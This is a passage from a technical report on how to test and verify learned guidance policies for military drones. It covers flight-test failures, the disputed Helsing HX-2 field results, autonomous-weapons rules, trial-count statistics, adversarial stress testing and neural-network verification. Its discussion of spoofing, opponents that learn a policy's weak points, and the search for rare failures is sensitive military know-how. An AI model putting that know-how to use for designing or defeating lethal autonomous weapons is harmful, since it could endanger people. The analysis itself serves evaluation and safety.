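van Hamersveld and colleagues think that the two flights that turned away from the moving virtual target had a common cause. The filter probably produced a range and position far outside anything in training, and the policy steered away from the target and reduced the throttle. The original input came from a perfect artificial box, so neither a poor camera nor an opponent was to blame. An error in the software between the sensor and the policy can be enough.

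A similar failure occurred with the stationary target. The researchers suspect that a bad filter estimate caused it, but they did not log the estimates on that flight and cannot rule out the policy.

In the first attempt on the real aircraft, the recognition software mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target, as did the human operators watching the camera feed. The policy pursued it normally and kept going on the filter's prediction after detections had stopped for 3.7 seconds. On another flight, the software detected nothing for at least 1.7 seconds, then found the real target, and the policy completed the interception. Training with long gaps in detection had taught the policy to keep flying through them, which helps if the target is real, but the training had included no false targets.

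The simulator also had a bug that made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The successful flights did not reveal the bug, and the team found it only afterward. The policy's success despite this substantial error in the physics supports the case for varied training. In a later simulation with the corrected physics, a policy intercepted 83% of targets when approaching from behind and 47% when approaching at a 45-degree angle. The 20 real attempts were too few to measure this difference.

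The aircraft swung its nose from side to side during the approach, and the swings grew with the estimated range to the target, regardless of the true range. The researchers considered several explanations, such as that the swings improved the range estimates or widened the search for a lost target, but confirmed none of them. Because the swings depended on the estimated range, an error in that input can change the aircraft's motion in a way that no designer chose.

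The flights exposed the policy to real camera noise and lost detections, which makes them more relevant to combat than flights with perfect tracking. The paper describes no jamming or spoofing. The team compared the policy with conventional guidance only in simulation, so it is unknown whether a conventional controller would have done better in the same flight conditions.

### The HX-2 and the claim of immunity

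No public source appears to describe Helsing's HX-2 strike drone as using reinforcement learning, but the drone's record is useful evidence about AI-equipped drones in general. Helsing claimed that onboard AI "ensures the HX-2 is immune to electronic warfare", according to Rozouvan's Janes report, *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*. Rozouvan explains this to mean that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets after losing its link to the operator. That is narrower than immunity. A drone that works without a data link can still follow a spoofed position or lose its target in smoke.

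In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. Only 25% of Helsing's HX-2 drones launched in frontline tests by a Ukrainian regiment, according to Kyiv Post, which relayed the report. According to the presentation, the drones lacked all the AI components they were supposed to have for finding targets visually and for guidance in the middle and final parts of the flight. Three of Bloomberg's sources also said that jamming near the front cut the links between Helsing's drones and their operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

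Helsing told Bloomberg that it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches. In a statement the same day, Helsing (2026) said that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for frontline use and that the unit that tested it had requested over 1,000 more. It also claimed hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said that its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

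Other figures from Ukraine are also well below Helsing's. Militarnyi's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper *WELT* cites a Ukrainian document that records five hits in 14 cases. The newspaper's reporters blamed mostly technical problems, including unstable video and limited ability to acquire targets. The touch controls also forced operators into risky manoeuvres. IMI, a German campaign group, quotes the newspaper as reporting that one unit's attack-drone missions ended in a hit or near hit about 40% of the time.

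Results were better at Project Flytrap, a US Army counter-drone exercise in Lithuania in spring 2026. The 17 HX-2s scored 15 hits and two near misses, according to an Axios report cited in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026). Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes the count to the US military, but the Army does not appear to have published the results itself. A Helsing representative confirmed that the trial had been successful.

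The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told Axios that users had described the HX-2 as able to "fly even under jamming". His account is second-hand, and flying under jamming is easier than hitting a target under jamming. The accounts don't specify which signals were jammed, how strongly, or on how many of the 17 flights.

### Which failures concern the AI?

Most of the reported HX-2 failures happened in parts of the system other than the policy, which can fail only if the drone has one and takes off.

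| Reported problem | What probably failed | What it reveals about a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone did not launch | The catapult, according to three of Bloomberg's sources | Nothing |
| AI components missing | Delivery or installation | Nothing, because absent software cannot choose an action |
| Jammed operator link | Radio connection | Nothing about the policy, but it shows why onboard guidance matters |
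| Unstable video | Camera or radio connection | Little, unless the onboard software used the same images |
| Faulty target tracking | Recognition or tracking software | Something about AI perception, but not about reinforcement learning |

The missing components also make it harder to compare results over time. If the drones in Ukraine lacked autonomous guidance and those in Lithuania had it, the two sets of results come from different weapons. A higher hit rate could mean that the AI worked, but it could equally be due to a repaired catapult, easier targets, weaker jamming or the presence of Helsing engineers at the exercise.

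In the newspaper's figures for the single Ukrainian unit, nearly one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight because of electronic interference or a technical defect. Another 15% were lost to enemy fire or failed because target tracking malfunctioned. Each figure combines enemy action with equipment faults, so neither shows how often jamming or software failure caused the loss.

### What public field reports leave out

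A hit rate depends on which drones are counted. In Lithuania, 15 of 17 drones hit their targets, but it is unclear from the accounts whether any others failed to launch. If only 25% of drones launch and 88% of those hit, then 22% of the drones that a unit tries to use reach their targets. The 22% combines figures from two different trials and is not an estimate for the HX-2. But a drone with those results could accurately be reported as having a hit rate of either 88% or 22%, depending on whether failed launches are counted.

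Investigators need logs to identify why a drone acted as it did. When a drone turns away from its target, the camera images, the filter's estimate and the policy's commands can show whether the recognition software lost the target, the filter got the range wrong, or the policy issued a poor command. Without such a record, van Hamersveld and colleagues could not determine why one of their approaches failed. No comparable log from a combat drone appears to be public. A strike drone usually destroys its own recorder, and jamming may block its transmissions, so the flights most affected by electronic warfare tend to have the poorest records.

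Independent observers are also scarce. Developers and their military partners supplied most of the information about the X-62A, Centaur and the Sandia drones. In the HX-2 dispute, Helsing has a commercial interest in the drone, and the unfavorable figures came from unnamed sources and unpublished documents. Neither side has released a flight-by-flight record that an outsider could check.

The reports on these tests describe no repeated runs of one frozen policy from the same starting position. The X-62A and Gripen teams deliberately varied the starts, which is sensible for finding weaknesses, and combat never repeats a situation exactly. The results therefore can't show how often a policy would choose a different action in the same scenario. A virtual target makes this practical to measure because its path is identical every time. A team could fly the same approach repeatedly, add the same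 recorded position error to half the flights, and compare the actions using complete logs.

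## What must a reliability claim show, and how many trials does it take?

A team that flew the same approach many times would still have to decide what the results must show. US rules for autonomous weapons require evidence that a weapon works against an adaptive opponent, but they don't specify how reliable it must be or how many trials are needed to show that.

### What official rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must also be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the previous version said "ensure" and calls the new wording "a softer requirement".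 The new wording is also more realistic, because no number of tests can ensure that a weapon works. However, the directive doesn't set a figure for how much confidence is sufficient, and leaves a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". In mid-August, before the 90-day deadline, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the 2023 version. It is unclear whether the update has appeared since.

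The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, warns that AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It recommends repeated rounds of testing and continued validation. However, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that when the GAO, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

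The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), requires developers to show that their systems are reliable, robust and secure.

Whether people can predict what a weapon will do also matters under international law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that difficulty in predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons makes it harder to obey the rules that protect civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two senses of "predictable". A system can be predictable because it performs as well as it did in tests, or because people can anticipate its individual actions. An interceptor that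 dodges at random might be predictable only in the first sense, while the ICRC is concerned with the effects of an attack.

No treaty yet specifies how predictable an autonomous weapon must be. A review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 by giving government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and the convention works by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

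### What a complete claim includes

A claim that a drone is "90% reliable" means little by itself. A complete claim names the task, the operating conditions, the interference, the software version, the criterion for success and the level of confidence. For the interceptor in the earlier examples, it might read:

*Version 3.1 of the policy passes within two metres of a target flying straight at up to 20 metres a second in at least 90% of engagements, in daylight and in winds below 8 metres a second, with satellite navigation jammed throughout, at 95% confidence.*

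A buyer could check every part of that sentence. If it didn't mention jamming, the 90% could come entirely from flights with a clear signal.

Published results rarely include all six parts. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) reports an 88% success rate for a simulated drone that must get past five hostile drones. One network predicts where the enemy will go next. Three learned policies specialise in cruising, avoiding detection and escaping. Each policy scores the possible actions at every step, and the drone takes the action whose score is furthest above that policy's average.

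| Part of the claim | What the 88% rests on |
|---|---|
| Task | Reaching a target zone in a 10-kilometre square while avoiding five hostile drones |
| Operating conditions | A two-dimensional simulation at fixed altitude |
| Interference | No sensor noise, jamming or spoofing in the tests; hostile drones follow a scripted rule |
| Software version | Policies trained for 40,000 simulated missions; no comparison of separate training runs |
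| Success criterion | Coming within 1 kilometre of the target |
| Confidence | No interval for the success rate; 50 runs per method |

The policy's drone flies at 25 metres a second and the hostile drones at 15, so it can outrun all of them. Fu and Yang call the method robust, but their tests do not include the disturbances it would have to withstand in a real battle. They describe one set-up with a fixed target and another in which the target moves to random places, but do not state which one produced the 88%.

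The comparison with other methods is also uncertain. A version without the prediction network succeeded in 80% of runs. With 50 runs each, that is 40 successes, against 44 with the network. If both versions had the same true success rate of 84%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The gap between the full version and a standard algorithm, which scored 64%, is much harder to attribute to chance. Two conventional methods scored 69% and 77%, but 50 runs can only produce multiples of 2%, so either those methods had a different number of runs or the figures contain an error.

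### How many trials are enough?

If a policy succeeds with probability r on every flight, and the flights are independent, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is rⁿ. To show at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough flights that a policy at or below 99% would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 flights without a failure. The table gives the counts for other reliability levels and for a test that allows one failure.

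| Reliability to be shown at 95% confidence | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If no failures are allowed, the number of flights needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many flights. At 20 flights a day, 299 flights take 15 days and 2,995 take about five months.

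A policy has to be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One with a true success rate of exactly 99% would complete 299 flights without a failure only about 5% of the time, while one at 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. The longer test, which adds 174 flights and allows one failure, would raise that 74% to 92%. The tester has to choose between the tests beforehand, because adding flights after a failure until the result looks acceptable changes the odds of passing.

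When a test includes failures, a confidence interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result. The usual exact method sets the lower end at the rate that would produce a result at least this good 2.5% of the time, and the upper end at the rate that would produce one at least this bad 2.5% of the time. For 15 successes in 17 flights, the lower end is about 64%, because a policy with that true success rate would succeed in 15 or more of 17 flights about once in 40 tests.

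| Result | Observed success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| 15 of 17 | 88% | 64% to 99% |
| 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 95% |
| 880 of 1,000 | 88% | 86% to 90% |

The Dutch interceptor succeeded in three of six attempts on a real aircraft, a result compatible with a policy that nearly always fails or one that usually works. The HX-2 hit its target in 15 of 17 flights in Lithuania. That rules out a hit rate of 50% under the same conditions, but the true rate could still be 70% or 95%.

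These intervals account only for chance. They don't reflect whether the flights included bad weather or a target that turned.

### Why each scenario needs more than one flight

Two policies can have the same success rate but fail for different reasons. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario, while policy B always succeeds in 90% of scenarios and always fails in the rest. A tester who picks 100 scenarios at random and flies each one once should expect about 90 successes from either policy. Each possible score is also as likely for A as for B, so flying more scenarios once each would not distinguish them, however many the tester added.

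A second flight in each scenario separates them.

| Result of two flights in the same scenario | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 81% | 90% |
| One success and one failure | 18% | 0% |
| Two failures | 1% | 10% |

If the tester flies each of 20 scenarios twice, policy A has about a 98% chance of producing at least one mixed pair, while policy B can never produce one.

If interceptors with policy A fail independently, sending two instead of one cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, because the second has a 90% chance of success when the first misses. Sending a second interceptor with policy B leaves the failure rate at 10%, because it fails in the same scenarios as the first. But a commander who knows those scenarios can use another weapon in them, so policy B's failures are easier to avoid.

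Most real policies lie between these extremes. Let pₛ be the success rate in scenario s and μ the average over all scenarios. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = average of pₛ(1 − pₛ) + variance of pₛ

The average of pₛ(1 − pₛ) measures variation within scenarios, such as the effect of sensor noise on repeated flights. The variance of pₛ measures how much scenarios differ in difficulty. The two add up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both policies, but all of the variation is within scenarios for policy A and between scenarios for policy B. A policy that succeeds every time in half the scenarios and 80% of the time in the other half has 0.08 within and 0.01 between. A tester who flies each scenario twice can estimate the part within scenarios directly, since it equals half the share of pairs with one success and one failure.

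Repeated flights make the estimate of the average success rate less precise if they replace flights in new scenarios. With S scenarios and k flights in each, the standard error of the average is:

√(variance between / S + variance within / (S × k))

For policy A, 100 flights give a standard error of 3 percentage points however the tester divides them among scenarios. For policy B, the standard error is 3 points with 100 scenarios flown once each, 4.2 points with 50 flown twice each, and 9.5 points with 10 flown ten times each. Flying many scenarios twice is therefore a better default than flying a few scenarios many times.

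The same arithmetic applies to flights that share a site, a day's weather or a jammer setting. If the correlation between results is ρ, then n flights under one set of conditions give about as much information as this number of independent flights:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 17 flights at one exercise would provide about as much information as three independent flights. The interval of 64% to 99% would then be far too narrow as a guide to performance at other sites.

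A tester also has to specify what stays fixed when a scenario is repeated. If a simulator reuses the same starting state and random seed, nearly all the variation appears to be between scenarios. If it repeats only the script, sensor noise and small differences in the starting state count as variation within scenarios. For the robot-arm policies described earlier, whose results were only weakly repeatable, one trial per scenario would have been a misleading guide to where they fail.

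A claim about a training method, rather than about one frozen policy, also needs several training runs, because even ten thousand flights of one policy can't show how much results vary between runs.

### Adding simulated runs to real flights

A team that can afford only 50 flights may have a simulator that runs thousands of missions overnight. It can combine the two if it also simulates the scenarios it flies:

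estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result)

Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second average covers only the scenarios with both a real flight and a simulated one, and it corrects the simulator's bias. If the simulated success rate is five percentage points too high, the correction lowers the estimate by about five points.

How much this helps depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome of individual scenarios. Suppose the success rate is 90% in both simulation and flight. Fifty flights alone give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. If simulated and real outcomes differ in 5% of scenarios, and there are enough simulated runs to make their own error negligible, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, the same as 90 flights alone. If the outcomes differ in 15% of scenarios, the standard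 error is 5.5 points, so the team would get a more precise estimate from the 50 flights alone, even though the simulator's average success rate is correct.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a related method on robot arms and reduced the physical testing needed for similar confidence limits by more than 20–25%. That reduction is useful, but far too small to make 50 flights as informative as 2,995. The correction also applies only to the conditions of the real flights. If none of them included spoofing, the team has not measured the simulator's bias under spoofing.

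### When an opponent adapts

The trial counts assume that every flight has the same chance of success and that no flight affects another. An opponent who learns breaks both assumptions. Suppose an opponent meets drones with policy B in random scenarios until one fails, and can then recreate that scenario. The first failure comes after nine successes on average. The opponent then repeats the scenario, and every later drone fails. Over 100 encounters, a policy that succeeded in 90% of tests succeeds about nine times.

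Against policy A, the same opponent gains nothing by repeating the scenario, because A's failures depend on chance. Tests can therefore give some warning of this danger if they include repeated flights. High variance between scenarios means there are weak points for an opponent to find. Low variance does not rule out weak points, since testers choose their scenarios from situations they have thought of. The superhuman Go program in the earlier section had an excellent record until opponents looked for positions outside ordinary play.

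To test a policy against "adaptive adversaries", as the directive requires, a tester can give an opposing team a fixed number of practice encounters and whatever information a real enemy could obtain. The tester then freezes both the policy and the team's tactics before counting successes, so the binomial arithmetic applies again. The claim has to describe the opponent's preparation, because a 90% success rate after 50 practice encounters is a different result from 90% against a team that has never seen the drone. An enemy with a captured drone and a simulator could have millions of practice encounters, so a trial that allows 50 is evidence only about a less capable opponent.

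The policy's developers can respond to new tactics too, but then the software changes.

### What a software update does to the evidence

After an update, the earlier flights are trials of a policy no longer in use. The Department of Defense directive requires testing of any changes made after the initial operational tests. It also requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval doesn't cover them. A small retraining run might not require that review, even if it changes how the drone acts.

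Repeating all 299 flights after every update would be impractical. Engineers can save effort by running the old and new versions in the same scenarios and looking only at those where the results differ. Suppose that in 200 simulated scenarios, the new version succeeds in 12 where the old one fails, and fails in three where the old one succeeds. If the two versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the new version is better on average.

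But the new version may also have introduced three failures that the average doesn't show. The engineers should rerun those three scenarios several times with both versions. If the new version keeps failing where the old one kept succeeding, the update has created a weakness. If both versions sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, the original difference may have been due to chance.

### Stopping early and picking winners

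A tester can get a misleading result by reporting only a favorable run of flights, even if the drone doesn't change. A policy with a true success rate of 90% takes about 200 flights on average to produce 29 successes in a row. A company that keeps flying until it gets such a streak, then reports only those 29 flights, appears to have shown 90% reliability at 95% confidence. But a policy with an 85% success rate would also eventually produce that streak.

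Flights are expensive, though, so it makes sense to stop once the answer is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for comparing two robot policies that lets researchers check the results after each trial and decide whether to continue. They can do this because the test sets its stopping limits in advance and accounts for the repeated checks. Large differences between policies then take fewer trials to detect than small ones.

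Choosing the best of many systems creates a similar bias. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from two US officials: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". If ten companies each enter a drone with a true success rate of 80%, and each drone makes 20 flights, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will succeed 19 or 20 times. That drone would look at least 95% reliable, although it is no better than the others. To get a fair estimate, the buyer has to fly the winner again and count only the new flights.

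Combat performance is also hard to use as evidence of reliability because nobody chooses the scenarios at random. Some units may send drones on missions where they expect success, while others may keep them for emergencies when everything else has failed. The same drone would then have a high success rate in one unit and a low one in another.

### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary trials can't realistically measure failures that happen once in tens of thousands of flights, and random simulation can be slow too. Suppose an interceptor's east–west position error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 metres. It hits a building if the error exceeds 20 metres to the east, which has a probability of about 0.000032, or once in 31,600 runs. An engineer would need about 3.2 million random runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10% of its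 value.

Importance sampling makes the failure common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. The engineer draws errors from a distribution centred on 20 metres instead of zero, with the same standard deviation, so that about half the runs end in a crash. Each crash then counts for less than one, according to how much more often the new distribution produces that error, x, than the original one does:

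weight = original probability density / new probability density = e^(8 − 0.8x)

A crash at an error of 20 metres has a weight of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of runs, estimates the original failure probability. In this example, about 450 runs give the same precision as 3.2 million random ones.

The method works this well only if the engineer already knows which errors cause failures. Suppose the interceptor also hits a building if the error exceeds 20 metres to the west. The true failure probability is then twice as high. But an error that far west is eight standard deviations from the centre of the new distribution, so the 450 runs will almost certainly include none. The engineer's estimate would be half the true probability, with a small calculated margin of error and nothing in the results to show that failures had been missed.

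Finding the failures is therefore a separate task. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced a method for this, adaptive stress testing, in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses disturbances such as sensor errors, gusts or another aircraft's turns. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.

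The penalty for improbability matters because any drone will crash if its sensors are wrong enough. If errors are independent and normally distributed, ten successive readings each off by one standard deviation in the same direction are about 1,800 times as likely as one reading off by five standard deviations and nine exact ones. The penalty would therefore steer the search toward the ten small errors, from which the engineer also learns more about how the drone might fail in practice.

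A search of this kind is hard to start when failures are so rare that it never finds one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2019) addressed this by using earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which fail more often. They trained a network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then concentrated the final policy's tests on those conditions and weighted the results as in importance sampling. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, this found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method depends on the final policy's failures resembling the earlier ones. If the last stage of training creates a new weakness, the predictor may direct the tests away from it.

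Developers of combat drones could use the same idea, because training produces many earlier versions of a policy. When the aim is to repair the policy, searching for failures also takes much less effort than running more random trials. A single reproducible crash can reveal a fault in the filter or a gap in the training scenarios.

### What a search without failures means

Finding no failures in 10,000 runs supports a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 only if the runs are independent and randomly sampled from real conditions. A search does not meet these requirements, because it chooses each run on the basis of earlier ones. If it finds no failures, they may be extremely rare, or the search may have kept testing the wrong conditions.

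Engineers can roughly estimate how well a search finds faults by planting some. They might plant 50 faults, each reversing the sign of one input in a small range of headings, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 20, its failure to find anything in the unmodified policy is weak evidence that the policy has no faults. If it finds 49, the evidence is stronger, but it still applies mainly to faults like those the engineers thought of planting.

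A search that finds failures can give their probability only if someone supplies a realistic probability for every disturbance, and the results for rare failures are very sensitive to those assumptions. In the example with the building to the east, raising the standard deviation of the position error from 5 to 6 metres makes a crash nearly 14 times as likely. A simulation with either value could reproduce ordinary flights well.

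It may be impossible to give a probability of electronic attack, because an enemy chooses when to jam or spoof a drone and may do so more often once it works. Engineers can still search for the weakest spoofing signal that causes a crash, or the shortest sensor loss that makes the drone miss. They can report the result as a limit, such as "no crash found with position errors below 15 metres", along with the search method and the number of runs. Such a limit is useful to a commander who knows what the enemy's equipment can do, but it can't be converted into a percentage of successful missions.

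## What can be proved about a policy, and what can a monitor catch?

A proof that a drone will not crash with position errors below 15 metres covers every such error, whereas a search that finds no crash has tried only some of them. Researchers can now prove that single decisions by fairly large networks meet a requirement, but for a drone's motion over time they can do so only with small networks and for a few seconds. Where no proof exists, a drone can carry a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the policy during flight and can override it.

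### Local robustness and the certified radius

A policy π is locally robust at an observation o if every observation o′ within a stated distance ε leads to the same action:

π(o′) = π(o) whenever ‖o′ − o‖ ≤ ε

A weaker version lets the action change as long as it stays safe. This suits policies with continuous outputs, such as a turn rate.

The certified radius is the size of observation error within which someone has proved that the action does not change. Suppose the policy scores every action and takes the one with the highest score. Let g(o) be the gap between that score and the next highest, and let L be the most that the gap can change per unit of change in the observation. Then:

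g(o′) ≥ g(o) − L × ‖o′ − o‖

The action cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, so the certified radius is g(o)/L. With a gap of 0.6 and a rate of 4, the radius is 0.15 units. If one unit stands for 100 metres, the proof covers position errors of up to 15 metres.

The 60-metre error that Zongo and colleagues allowed in their simulations is four times as large. The action might still stay the same, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The policy would need a gap of 2.4 or a rate of 1 to guarantee it. An error of 60 metres in both horizontal directions at once is 85 metres in a straight line and would need an even larger gap.

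L is hard to calculate exactly, but multiplying together the most that each layer of the network can stretch a difference gives a quick upper limit. If three layers can each stretch it fourfold, the limit is 64, and the certified radius shrinks to less than a metre even if the true value of L is only 4.

A large radius also doesn't mean that a policy is good. A policy that always turns left has an unlimited radius. A useful policy has to choose different actions for different inputs, and at the boundary between two actions the gap and the radius are both zero. Engineers therefore have to choose where they need robustness, such as whenever another aircraft is within 300 metres.

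### Exact solvers and the ACAS Xu networks

In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the neuron is on) or zero if it is not (the neuron is off). Once a solver fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input in the region breaks the requirement.

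A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for the solver to try one by one. The solver looks for an input that breaks the requirement. It fixes one neuron as on and checks whether such an input could still exist. If not, it discards every combination with that neuron on, then repeats the check with the neuron off. Many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the region, which removes further combinations. The solver stops when it finds a counterexample or has ruled out every combination. Ruling out every combination proves that the requirement holds throughout the region.

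The classic test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They learned by imitating a precomputed table of advice rather than by trial and error, but they do the same job as a policy. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. One requirement is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

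*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this benchmark has changed. Four of its ten requirements apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT, a French verifier, solved each of the first 28 in about two seconds or less.

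### Bound propagation

Faster verifiers avoid checking most of the on–off combinations by calculating limits on each neuron's output. Suppose x is a target's sideways offset in hundreds of metres, between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs max(0, x), another outputs max(0, −x), and the strength of the turn is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the turn strength never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method keeps a separate range for each neuron. Both can output anything from 0 to 1, so their sum might reach 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never on together, but separate ranges lose that connection. Linear bounds preserve it:

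max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2

max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the engineer adds the two bounds, x cancels out and the limit is 1, which proves the requirement.

In a larger network, linear bounds can also be too loose. The verifier then uses branch and bound: it splits the problem, for example into x below zero and x above zero, and bounds each part separately. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once. α,β-CROWN uses this method and won the 2026 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) against 12 other tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before.

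The number of weights and other adjustable parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

| Problem set in 2026 | Network | Best tool's result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of a photograph | 138 million parameters | Proved all 18 |
| Images of objects, with networks trained to be provably robust | Six networks of medium size | Settled 38 of 60 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Proved none; found counterexamples to 36 of 45 |

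The traffic-sign networks round their internal values to plus or minus one, which makes them small and fast but evidently hard to prove anything about. All three sets are image classifiers. A policy that acts on camera images faces the same difficulties, but one with a few dozen position and speed inputs should usually be easier to verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once while solving 3,164 problems, and the worst tool did so 955 times. Rounding adds borderline cases, because a verifier may calculate a slightly different output from the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues want future solvers to write out their proofs so that another program can check them.

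### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing only has to run the network, unlike solvers and bound propagation, which analyse the inside of it. At each decision, the drone's computer makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and runs the policy on all of them. The drone then takes the action the policy chose most often. A small shift in the original observation changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the drone's action when a large majority of the copies agree.

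If a share p of all possible noisy copies leads to the same action, and p is above one half, then:

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 50 metres and p = 0.9, the radius is 64 metres.

The computer can only estimate p from a sample. If 100 copies all lead to the same action, p is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 94 metres. But that confidence level allows a false certificate in up to 5% of decisions, or up to 2.5 times a second at 50 decisions a second. If engineers accept a false certificate in only one decision in a million, the radius falls to 57 metres. Testing 100 copies for each decision would also require the drone to run its network 5,000 times a second.

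The added noise also makes the policy's input less accurate, so an interceptor that has to pass within two metres of its target could not use 50 metres of noise in its final approach.

Smoothing can also cover a whole flight. In this version, the computer adds noise to each observation once, without a vote. If a share p of flights succeeds with the noise alone, then under attack:

share of successful flights ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

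B is the square root of the sum of the squared errors that the opponent adds across all observations. If 95% of flights succeed with 50-metre noise, the guaranteed success rate falls to 67% when one observation is wrong by 60 metres. If that error lasts ten seconds, B reaches about 1,340 metres and the guaranteed rate is practically zero. The drone may still succeed under persistent spoofing, but this proof gives no useful minimum for how often.

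### From one decision to a flight

A flight can fail even when every decision in it stays within its proven limits. Suppose a proof shows that sensor error can change the drone's speed by at most half a metre a second. An error that always pushes in the same direction can still carry the drone far off course, into a state that nobody checked.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems (2026)* therefore treats verifying control systems separately from verifying single networks, because the requirement concerns the aircraft's states. Closed-loop reachability is one way to check that requirement. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as every position within a metre of the launch point. It calculates limits on the actions the policy could take from that set, uses the equations of motion to find a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from the new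 box. If no box touches a building, no flight from the starting set will hit one, provided the equations are right.

The boxes tend to grow faster than the true set of states. If a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original, even if the true set has not grown. If the motion is chaotic, the true set grows too, and no choice of shape can prevent that.

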